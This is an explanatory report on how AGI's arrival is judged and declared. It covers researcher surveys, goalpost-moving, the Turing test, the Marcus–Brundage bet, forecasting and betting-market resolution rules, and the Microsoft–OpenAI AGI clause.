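People who deny that AGI has arrived often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents answered before OpenAI released o3 and were predicting what one method would achieve. A researcher could have doubted that scaling would be enough and still believe that later models, trained in other ways as well, are AGI.

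An older survey came closer to asking about a declaration. In autumn 2023, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. The 231 who answered its AGI questions were almost evenly split. Some who said no may have expected AGI to arrive without a consensus, which is roughly what Agüera y Arcas says has happened.

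Large surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about risks, benefits and dates, so there is no good count of those who think AGI already exists, and neither side can claim that most experts agree with it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), probably the largest recent survey, reached more than 4,000 researchers. It asked about their attitudes to a variety of issues to find out whether the few powerful voices that dominate public debate represent researchers' opinions.

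Members of the public expected AGI much sooner than most researchers did. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) presents a nationally representative survey of Americans, with 3,500 responses from one round in 2021 and two in 2023. The median forecast for AGI was two years away, whereas AI researchers surveyed in 2023, who were asked a different question, gave even odds by 2047. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds wide gaps between experts and the public over how AI will affect employment, the economy and healthcare.

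None of these figures shows how many people would call a current system AGI. A useful survey would name a model, give respondents a definition such as the Charter's, and ask whether the model meets it. Asking the same people again using Chen and colleagues' definition would show how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

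## When changing the test is fair and when it moves the goalposts

People who deny that AGI has arrived have often rejected a test after a machine passed it. Their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for AGI after seeing a result to keep the same verdict. The accusation is sometimes right, but researchers can also learn that a test was bad by seeing a machine pass it.

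### The AI effect

In *Machines Who Think* (2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox". Once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence, and AI researchers are left with the problems nobody has solved. Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* spread a shorter version, which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." This pattern is called the AI effect. Reading printed text and recognising speech, for example, were once central problems in AI, and most people now think of both as ordinary software.

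The pattern alone doesn't show that anyone has been unfair. If one researcher said in 1960 that chess required intelligence, and another says in 2026 that lasting memory does, neither has changed their mind. A single critic can also point to a new failure every year without changing the standard. If AGI must be able to do whatever an ordinary adult can, each important failure is a new counterexample. The standard changes only when the critic starts demanding something ordinary adults can't do.

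### A rule for judging a change

Suppose a school lets pupils skip spelling lessons if they pass a test, and one pupil passes by reading the answers reflected in a window. The school can fairly change the test, because everyone would have agreed beforehand that copying doesn't show an ability to spell. But if the pupil had passed by learning the words, the school couldn't fairly announce afterwards that spelling had never mattered.

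By the same reasoning, changing a test for AGI is fair if nobody had called the old test sufficient, or if a machine passed it in a way that shows it measured something else. In either case, the reason for the change must be one that people would have accepted before they saw the result. It is unfair to drop a test that people had called sufficient only because a machine passed it.

Nobody can observe what people would have accepted, but two checks are practical. The first is whether anyone published the reason for changing the test before the result, and the second is whether the critic applies the same reason to humans. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people call a system "just computation" once they understand how it works. That reason fails the second check, because nobody would call a chess champion unintelligent after neuroscientists explained how the champion's brain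 works.

### Chess

Some researchers once treated chess as close to a sufficient test. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics objected that it had relied on brute force, searching about 200 million positions a second.

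Deep Blue's method was of little use for anything except chess. That is a better objection than "brute force", if "brute force" means only that the machine was fast. Newell and his colleagues had reason to expect more from a chess machine, since a person who plays chess well can usually learn many other things. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without being able to do so.

This objection also predated the result. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to give computers adult skill at draughts or intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Dropping chess as a test was therefore fair under the rule, but anyone who had called chess sufficient should still have admitted publicly that they were wrong.

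### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. Turing thought the questions could cover almost any field of human activity. He argued that if people couldn't tell the two apart, they would have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent, so he came close to saying that passing the test was enough to show intelligence.

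Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questioning. He didn't specify who the interrogators should be or what they should gain from a correct answer.

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who argued in *Nature* that current models qualify as AGI.) Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 of these games.

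Some models received instructions to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMA 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
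| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

Both the students and the Prolific participants picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. Turing's forecast set a lower bar, which GPT-4.5 and LLaMA met even without the persona, because interrogators were right only 64 per cent of the time with GPT-4.5 and 62 per cent with LLaMA. ELIZA and GPT-4o did not meet it.

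The conversations show that the test measured conversational style more than knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They mostly explained their choices by the style of the messages or the flow of the conversation. One of the more reliable signs of a human was that the witness didn't know something, so a very knowledgeable machine has to hide some of what it knows in order to pass. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought it was too rude to be an AI.

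Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a system seems and does not directly test intelligence. They don't think the persona was merely a trick, because to win a game the model had to seem more human than a real person. That makes the result impressive as evidence of social skill and imitation.

It is fair to drop the Turing test as proof of intelligence because critics had objected for decades that human judges are easy to fool. Jones and Bergen trace that objection back to 1964. "Levels of AGI" gave the same reason, but also noted that language models already pass some versions of the test, which would be an unfair reason on its own.

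Making the test harder can also be fair. Turing intended the questions to cover almost any field of human activity, and the median game had eight messages, which is far too few for that. Jones and Bergen suggest longer conversations, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers. A critic who adopts such a version should say how long the conversation will last before a machine tries it, because otherwise the critic can keep lengthening it after every pass.

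### Harder cases

ARC Prize has replaced each ARC-AGI test with a new one, which is easy to call fair because the foundation had already said that a high score would not prove AGI. The rule is harder to apply to discoveries in mathematics. Before the Navier–Stokes proof, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus had discounted AI's solutions to some Erdős problems as quick recombinations of known techniques. A critic who says the same about Navier–Stokes is giving a reason that was already in use before the result. But the reason fails the second check if the critic would call a person intelligent for the same proof. The critic could fix the objection by describing, before the next result, a discovery that would count.

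Edward Feser has not moved the goalposts, because he never accepted that success at any list of tasks could show intelligence. A position like his can be consistent and still be useless for deciding whether a particular system qualifies as AGI.

The rule also applies to a developer who rejects a test that its own model failed. OpenAI criticised the ARC-AGI-3 harness only after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored badly with it. It objected that the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Although the timing looks suspicious, anyone could have accepted this objection before the test, because human players remember their earlier reasoning.

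### Standards that move down or sideways

People who say AGI has arrived can also change the standard. When Jensen Huang said so in March 2026, his example was an AI building a billion-dollar business that did not have to last. According to R&D World, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Capable people built Nvidia, so his standard was well below what capable people can do.

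In September he declared AGI again for a different reason. TechSpot (2026) points out that he cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw in March, but was responding to the launch of Astra in September. The second declaration was redundant if the first was correct. This is a sideways move, because the new evidence is neither clearly stronger nor clearly weaker than the old. The $100 billion profit standard that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on is also a sideways move, because it measures income instead of ability.

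Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse people who declare AGI of confusing high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which has historically been central to the idea. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition supports them, because it required systems usable in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. By that standard, replacing flexibility with a set of scores weakens the requirement, unless someone has shown that the scores predict flexibility.

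Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the mystique of a fringe ideology. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. A definition that suits its author may still be a good one, so their argument is a reason to look at how a company has used its definitions over time.

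### OpenAI's changing wording

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in terms of autonomy and paid work. *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a post OpenAI published in February 2023, uses the wording "generally smarter than humans", which includes neither.

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a scale with five levels, which Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes:

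| Level | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Take actions as an agent |
| 4 | Help with invention |
| 5 | Do the work of an entire organisation |

OpenAI executives said the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. The scale didn't mention AGI, and Goldman asked whether AGI belonged at level 4, level 5 or a later one. She suggested that OpenAI might have left the term out because it frightens people, and that the vagueness might be deliberate, since the company stood to gain when its board decided that it had reached AGI.

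The standards don't form a simple sequence from hard to easy. A system that answered any question better than a person, but acted only when asked, would fail the Charter's test of autonomy. It might still count as "generally smarter than humans", and it would be at level 2 on the scale. A system that did most office jobs well but couldn't coordinate them might meet the Charter's standard but miss level 5. OpenAI never withdrew the older wording after adopting the new, so in September 2026 critics could still discuss both definitions as current.

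By then, Sam Altman had dismissed "AGI" as marketing, and Greg Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra briefing, according to Siegler. Altman's complaint that the term is poorly defined is fair under the rule, because he and others had made it for years. But OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If the term is irrelevant, outsiders need another way to tell what the mission commits the company to.

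OpenAI never turned any of its definitions of AGI into a test with tasks and a pass mark, so each change in wording gave the company more freedom to choose when to say that AGI had arrived. Its record doesn't show, however, that it dropped a sufficient test because a model had passed or failed it.

### When a concept becomes sharper

People also change definitions innocently, when they learn more about a subject and find that an old word covers several different things. In 2006, after astronomers had found other bodies much like Pluto, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded it. The new definition applied to every body orbiting the Sun, not only to Pluto.

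AI research has had similar surprises. In 1950 no machine could chat convincingly, so Turing had little reason to separate sounding human from being intelligent. Jones and Bergen suggest he may have seen intelligence as the biggest obstacle to seeming human. Now that machines can sound human without being fully intelligent, a definition that distinguishes the two is an improvement.

New knowledge can also justify an easier test. Someone who once thought intelligence required a body could reasonably change their mind after seeing what language models do without one. Such a change is in good faith if the new definition applies equally to every system and to people, and if its author accepts verdicts they don't like. Huang's two declarations don't meet these conditions, because he never set out a general standard that would apply to other systems too.

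### Ten tasks written down in advance

The simplest way to avoid moving the goalposts is to write down the criteria before the result is known. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, did this on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks and sets out their bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

They drew the tasks from lists that Marcus had published in 2023 and 2024, but left out physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They describe four tasks as suitable for ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability and four as reaching the limits of the most able people. Taken in order, the tasks divide like this:

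| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; do much the same for a new novel; write engaging, accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
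| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Whoever wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity and Brundage $20,000, and the winner will choose the charity for the loser's money. With those stakes, an ordinary bettor in Brundage's position would need to be at least 91 per cent sure of winning to expect to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 0.91). In early 2025, well before Astra, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance.

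On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He called the model impressive and said it would be great to see whether it could make progress on them, so his count of zero may partly reflect a lack of trials. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received early access.

The public evidence is now strongest for three of the tasks. Astra's efficient play in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games is good evidence for the video-game task, but those games are small and turn-based, and the bet requires "almost any" new game. Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof, which AGI Society noted, is relevant to the last task, and the internal OpenAI model that found the proof may have completed the discovery task. None of these results settles a task under the bet's terms, so the confirmed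 count is still zero.

The threshold is also higher than it looks. A system that did all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the remaining four, and hardly anyone can do even one of those. Missing the threshold would therefore not show that AI falls short of an ordinary adult. A reader commenting on the bet thought the books, screenplays and discoveries came close to requiring superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

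Analysts at Forrester make a related complaint, that Marcus moved the goalposts towards superintelligence when he answered Huang with the ten tasks instead of the ten-ability definition. The dates don't support this, since the tasks came about ten months before the definition and 20 months before Astra. Nobody had published a score showing that Astra met the definition either.

Forrester's analysts are right that some of the tasks are too hard to be a necessary test for AGI. Marcus and Brundage had said only that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality, so the list was a fair challenge to Huang, but an AI's failure on it couldn't prove him wrong. Someone who has published two standards can also pick whichever suits the latest result, unless they have said in advance which one decides the question.

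### What written criteria leave open

A written criterion still needs someone to interpret it. The bet gives that job to a panel that both men must accept, which has broad discretion and can take months if necessary. The judges must decide what counts as an "engaging" obituary or a Pulitzer-calibre book, and careful judges could disagree about either. They must also decide how much tailoring to each task is acceptable, because the terms allow some but rule out using ten entirely separate systems for the ten tasks.

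Under the terms, the judges must also consider whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has tried it, so they may have to estimate what a system could do instead of watching it do the task. Marcus and Brundage suggest a rough limit of a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, so it would fit the computing budget only if an hour of one agent's work cost less than about $1.14.

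The two men changed the wording after they had signed. They added that the biographies and obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. They also narrowed the proof task after Ernest Davis, who had devised it, talked with the mathematician Daniel Litt. The AI must now convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or need limited extra reading. The limit on extra reading was still marked "to be announced".

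This change made the task easier, but it was fair under the rule. Litt's concern was about how the challenge was built, and it would have been just as reasonable whichever side it helped.

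## How forecasting questions and betting markets decide that AGI has arrived

Forecasting sites and betting markets publish resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question, because their thousands of users have never met. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, by contrast, can leave hard cases to judges they both accept. Some resolution criteria depend on what an AI system can do and others on what a company announces, so the same system can count as AGI under one kind and not under the other.

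### Metaculus's "weakly general" question

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks users of the forecasting platform Metaculus to predict a date. The question resolves when a single unified software system can pass four tests that a typical college-educated person should find easy. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes all four tests.

| Test | What the system must do | Evidence so far |
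|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win silver in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test |
| Common sense | Score 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Credited to GPT-3 |
| School mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT from pictures of the pages | Credited to GPT-4 |
| Video game | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* with under 100 hours of play | No accepted result |

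A Winograd question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "Ravi lent Tom his coat because he was cold", the reader has to know that people lend coats to whoever is cold to work out that "he" is Tom.

Ethan Mollick counted the first three tests as met in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited them to three different models, though the question requires a single model. A newer model could probably pass all three. The SAT test's training-data condition is harder to meet, because it allows fewer than ten SAT exams and a model trained on much of the internet very likely exceeds that limit. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation test is the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to make the system fail. Most interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study made small talk, so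 a strict judge could refuse to count GPT-4.5's success.

The remaining test is the Atari game, in which an explorer collects keys and avoids traps in a set of underground rooms. Points are rare and a badly timed jump is fatal, so a program that presses buttons at random learns almost nothing. A hundred hours of play, or 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, is plenty for a person, but programs that learned Atari games by trial and error usually needed far more. The game matters because it requires the system to act, remember where it has been and recover from mistakes, while the other three tests resemble exams.

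GPT-6 Astra could probably meet this requirement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra finished Portal, a much more modern puzzle game, by itself for $571 in tokens, and ARC Prize found that it plays unfamiliar turn-based games very efficiently. But both results are for other games, so someone still has to test it on the required game and publish the result. The rule also limits hours of play but doesn't ban walkthroughs, which a language model may well have read.

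Metaculus requires a "unified" system, so a developer cannot combine a chatbot with a separate game-playing program and call the pair one system. The system must be integrated enough to explain its answer to an exam question, or to describe its progress while it plays. A trader in Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited the Atari game and the "unified system" requirement as the two reasons for betting No. That market also required "industry experts" to agree that the system qualified. Another trader refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased.

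### The harder question, and the dates

Metaculus opened a second question in August 2020, about the first "general" AI system. Its tests can include tasks that only "at least some humans" can do, a much higher bar than tasks a typical graduate finds easy. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria. The first is a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and judges have instructions to ask difficult questions. GPT-4.5 has passed a five-minute Turing test, which falls far short of this requirement.

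The system must also direct a robot to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. It must average 90 per cent on the knowledge test MMLU, with at least 75 per cent in every subject, and solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS at the first attempt. Leading models had passed 90 per cent on MMLU overall by early 2025. The robot requirement means that a system could do all the work of an accountant and still fail because it couldn't carry out a physical task.

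Some people think even these criteria are too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model that can't develop truly new abilities could meet them all. The market stood at 76 per cent, but only seven people had traded, and its creator will settle it by judging whether the system that meets the criteria feels like AGI.

At some point between late July and late October 2026, Metaculus showed these forecasts, which may date from before or after Astra's release:

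| Question | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Metaculus' median date for the weakly general question slipped by about 18 months between December 2024 and June 2026, from 11 December 2026 to 23 June 2028, even though AI progressed rapidly over that period. It then came forward by nearly ten months. The general question's median also moved both ways. It was April 2030 in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) as of February 2025, June 2033 that August, and later November 2030. The weakly general date may have slipped because forecasters were waiting for someone to attempt the Atari game, which would make the date partly a forecast of researchers' interest in the game.

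Both questions ask when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A model that could pass every test would therefore not resolve them if it were private or nobody had tested it. A delay in testing or announcing a system can distort other forecasts. Metaculus users expected a gap of about 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligence. If nobody tests a capable system on the Atari game for a year, the measured gap will be a year shorter, even though AI will have developed no faster.

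### What Polymarket and Kalshi pay out on

On a betting market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 14 cents implies roughly a 14 per cent chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests that the big exchanges may lack the right questions, and notes that many important questions concern distant events or are hard to resolve. Exchanges sometimes list contracts on a capability. In March 2024, Kalshi filed one on whether an AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted. But the main AGI contracts on both exchanges depend on an announcement, which is usually easier to check than an ability.

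Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* resolves to Yes if OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" announces by the end of 2026 that OpenAI has created an AGI. The primary source is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts. The price of Yes was 14 per cent in May 2026. By 3 June it was 12 per cent and people had traded only about $78,000, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). The 2024 edition, with the same wording, drew about $1 million from 3,032 traders, according to Struct's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI in 2024*.

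Kalshi's market has a more misleading title, which refers to achieving AGI when the rule requires only an announcement. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces the rule, under which the longest contract pays if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". The US regulator's record, CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), instead has the wording "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" An announcement sounds more deliberate than a claim, which an executive can make in passing.

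In spring 2026 Kalshi's traders put the chance of an AGI announcement at 15 per cent before 2027, 26 per cent before 2028 and 44 per cent before 2030. These figures are rough. When Octagon AI recorded the prices in February, a Yes on the 2030 contract cost 41 cents and a No cost 63. The No price implies a 37 per cent chance of Yes, so the market's estimate could have been anywhere from 37 to 41 per cent.

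Kalshi's contracts for 2024 and 2025 both settled as No. Vahid Kazemi had posted in December 2024 that "we have already achieved AGI," so a staff member's opinion evidently wasn't enough. Altman told Forbes in early 2026 that "we basically have built AGI," but both exchanges were still trading their 2026 contracts that spring, so neither had treated even the chief executive's hedged comment as decisive.

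A question about whether any company will claim AGI also needs rules for which companies and which claims count. Metaculus asked whether a "major AI lab" would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI, and in August of that year its forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent. Integral AI's press release in December would have been a poor fit for the question, because the company is small and called its model only "AGI-capable".

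### Whether Brockman's remark counts

Polymarket's rule requires an official representative to announce that OpenAI has created an AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was speaking to reporters at a company briefing, so he was an official representative in any ordinary sense, and the rule doesn't expressly require him to be stating company policy. But he gave only a hedged personal view that "we're there".

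Press reports don't settle the matter. Some headlines reported that OpenAI or Brockman had said AGI had arrived. Marcus wrote on launch day of Brockman's "claims about it being AGI", but Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, wrote the next morning that OpenAI had not officially declared anything. Bauschard reads the remark as a claim about history, that people may one day date the start of an era to about now. Because credible writers disagreed this much, Polymarket had no consensus to use, and No is the better answer, though Yes would not be absurd.

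Kalshi's rule gives a clearer No, because it names only OpenAI as the speaker and as the source, and OpenAI's release post doesn't call Astra AGI. Other wordings would have given other answers:

| Rule | Whose words count | Brockman's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 2026 | OpenAI or an official representative | Probably No, but arguable |
| Kalshi | OpenAI | No |
| Manifold's 2025 rule, moved to 2026 | OpenAI or a top executive | Probably Yes |
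| Manifold's GPT-5 rule, applied to Astra | OpenAI, including key executives | Probably No |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Nobody's | Irrelevant |

Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* names Brockman as an example of an executive whose claim would count, so his "we're there" would probably have been enough. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* also accepts executives' statements, but only if they are about the particular model, and Brockman never said outright that Astra was AGI.

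It is unclear how either exchange treated the remark. The latest prices on record are from June for Polymarket and spring for Kalshi, and there is no known settlement or formal dispute. Unless the 2026 contracts have already settled, a clearer statement from OpenAI before the end of December could still decide them.

### Who settles a dispute

Polymarket settles its markets through UMA, a blockchain-based system. An approved proposer puts down a deposit and submits an outcome, which stands if nobody objects within a short period. Anyone who objects must also put down a deposit, and if the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote on it. The system rewards voters who side with the majority and penalises those who don't, so each voter has a reason to guess how the others will vote as well as to read the rule.

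ClearMarket gives this market a C for clarity, partly because the rule accepts several sources and has no way to settle conflicts between them. In a dispute over Brockman, one side could cite OpenAI's release post and the other could cite the headlines, and the voters would have to decide which mattered more.

Kalshi itself decides whether an event has happened. Its terms for another AI contract let it review an outcome before settlement at its "sole discretion" and end the contract early if the event happens. If the OpenAI contracts have the same terms, Kalshi could have paid out in September had it thought the remark was enough.

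Announcement markets are unusually vulnerable because a few people can decide the outcome by speaking. Kalshi bans trading by employees of the organisation that supplies the result, people with inside information and anyone able to influence the outcome. These rules bar OpenAI's staff, including Brockman, from trading these contracts. The Information has reported that companies are scrambling to stop employees using confidential information to bet on prediction markets.

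### Why forecasts that look opposed can agree

Suppose Lena and Omar both expect a system to pass the four tests for weakly general AI in 2027, a robot to finish the model Ferrari in 2031, and OpenAI to avoid the word "AGI" until 2035. If Lena answers Metaculus's first question and Omar answers the second, their dates for AGI will be four years apart even though they share the same beliefs. Both will bet against an announcement from OpenAI before 2030.

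Forecasts about AGI can differ because they concern different events or use different definitions. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported Kalshi and Polymarket odds of 11 to 15 per cent that OpenAI would announce AGI the next year, alongside a Manifold forecast that AGI was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after. These numbers don't conflict, because the Kalshi and Polymarket odds concern what one company will say within a year, while the Manifold forecast concerns when AGI will arrive. The writer Andy Matuschak calls GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" and notes that Metaculus has stricter criteria even for weak AGI. On his view, a person can believe that AGI arrived in 2023 and still forecast a future date on Metaculus. He argues that any forecast of AGI must depend on a particular definition.

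The price of an announcement also can't be turned back into a forecast of ability without knowing how the company behaves. Suppose traders think there is a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI will have AGI by some standard before the deadline. If it would announce AGI in 20 per cent of the cases where it had it and 5 per cent of the cases where it didn't, the chance of an announcement is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 14 per cent.

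Now suppose they think the chance of AGI is only 10 per cent, but expect a bolder company, which would announce it in half of the cases where it had it and a tenth of the cases where it didn't:

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14 per cent.

Both sets of beliefs fit Polymarket's price in May 2026. A market on whether Anthropic will announce AGI could stay near zero however good the company's models became, because its leaders avoid the term. If the price in a market on an OpenAI announcement had jumped after Brockman's briefing, traders might have been impressed by Astra, or they might only have concluded that OpenAI's executives were growing more willing to use the word.

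## Contracts and company promises that depend on AGI

For almost seven years, Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI gave it rights that would end or shrink once OpenAI had AGI, so declaring that AGI had arrived could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars.

A trigger is a condition that brings a consequence into force once it is met. OpenAI listing its shares on a stock exchange would be a good trigger because anyone can check whether it has happened. "OpenAI has built AGI" is a bad trigger unless the parties also agree on what AGI means and who decides whether OpenAI has built it.

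### The Microsoft clause from 2019 to 2026

| Version | Who declares AGI | Standard | Who checks | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Unstated in the announcement | The Charter's definition | Unstated | Microsoft's licence would not cover it |
| Board's role, public by 2024 | OpenAI's board | The Charter's definition | Nobody outside OpenAI | AGI excluded from the licence and other commercial terms |
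| Profit standard, agreed in 2023 | Presumably the board | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Unknown | Presumably the same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Unpublished | Independent expert panel | Microsoft loses exclusivity, revenue share and research rights |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | "Unchanged" | The same panel | The same |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nobody | Nothing in the announced terms |

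In July 2019, OpenAI announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in a post by Greg Brockman (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI needed money for computing but didn't want to become a product company, so it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field as well as a world expert, and more fields than any one person, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach.

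The contract, which became public in 2026 as a court exhibit, set a different standard from Brockman's. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document defines AGI in almost the same words as the Charter, by autonomy and economically valuable work. A system that did most jobs better than people but composed mediocre music would have met the contract's definition but not Brockman's.

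OpenAI later wrote on its website that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that such a system fell outside Microsoft's licences. Goldman quoted the passage in July 2024. The directors ran a non-profit and were supposed to put its mission first, but they still belonged to one of the two parties. The current version of the page, *Our structure*, no longer gives the board this task.

A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft added a profit threshold for AGI. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which put the threshold at systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.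 OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

The figure is less precise than it looks, because the reported test was the ability to generate the profit, and someone would have had to forecast years of prices, sales and costs to apply it. A system that did everyone's job could also fail the test if competitors sold the same thing cheaply. The standard made more sense as a commercial term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors what it owed them. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the exclusion on OpenAI's website, and neither company had published the agreement.

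In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still declare when AGI had arrived, but that "an independent expert panel" would verify the declaration. Microsoft would now lose less when that happened, because it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. That access would last only through 2030 even without AGI.

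On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced an investment from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They didn't publish the definition. The 2019 wording became public during a trial that spring, but it is unclear whether the profit standard still applied in February.

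Two months later the companies dropped the condition. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20 per cent.

The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude from its phrase about progress that the AGI clause is gone. They are almost certainly right about the payments. The announcement doesn't cover the research methods, so the smaller right to those methods could in principle still depend on AGI, though Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggered anything.

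### Who gained from an early date

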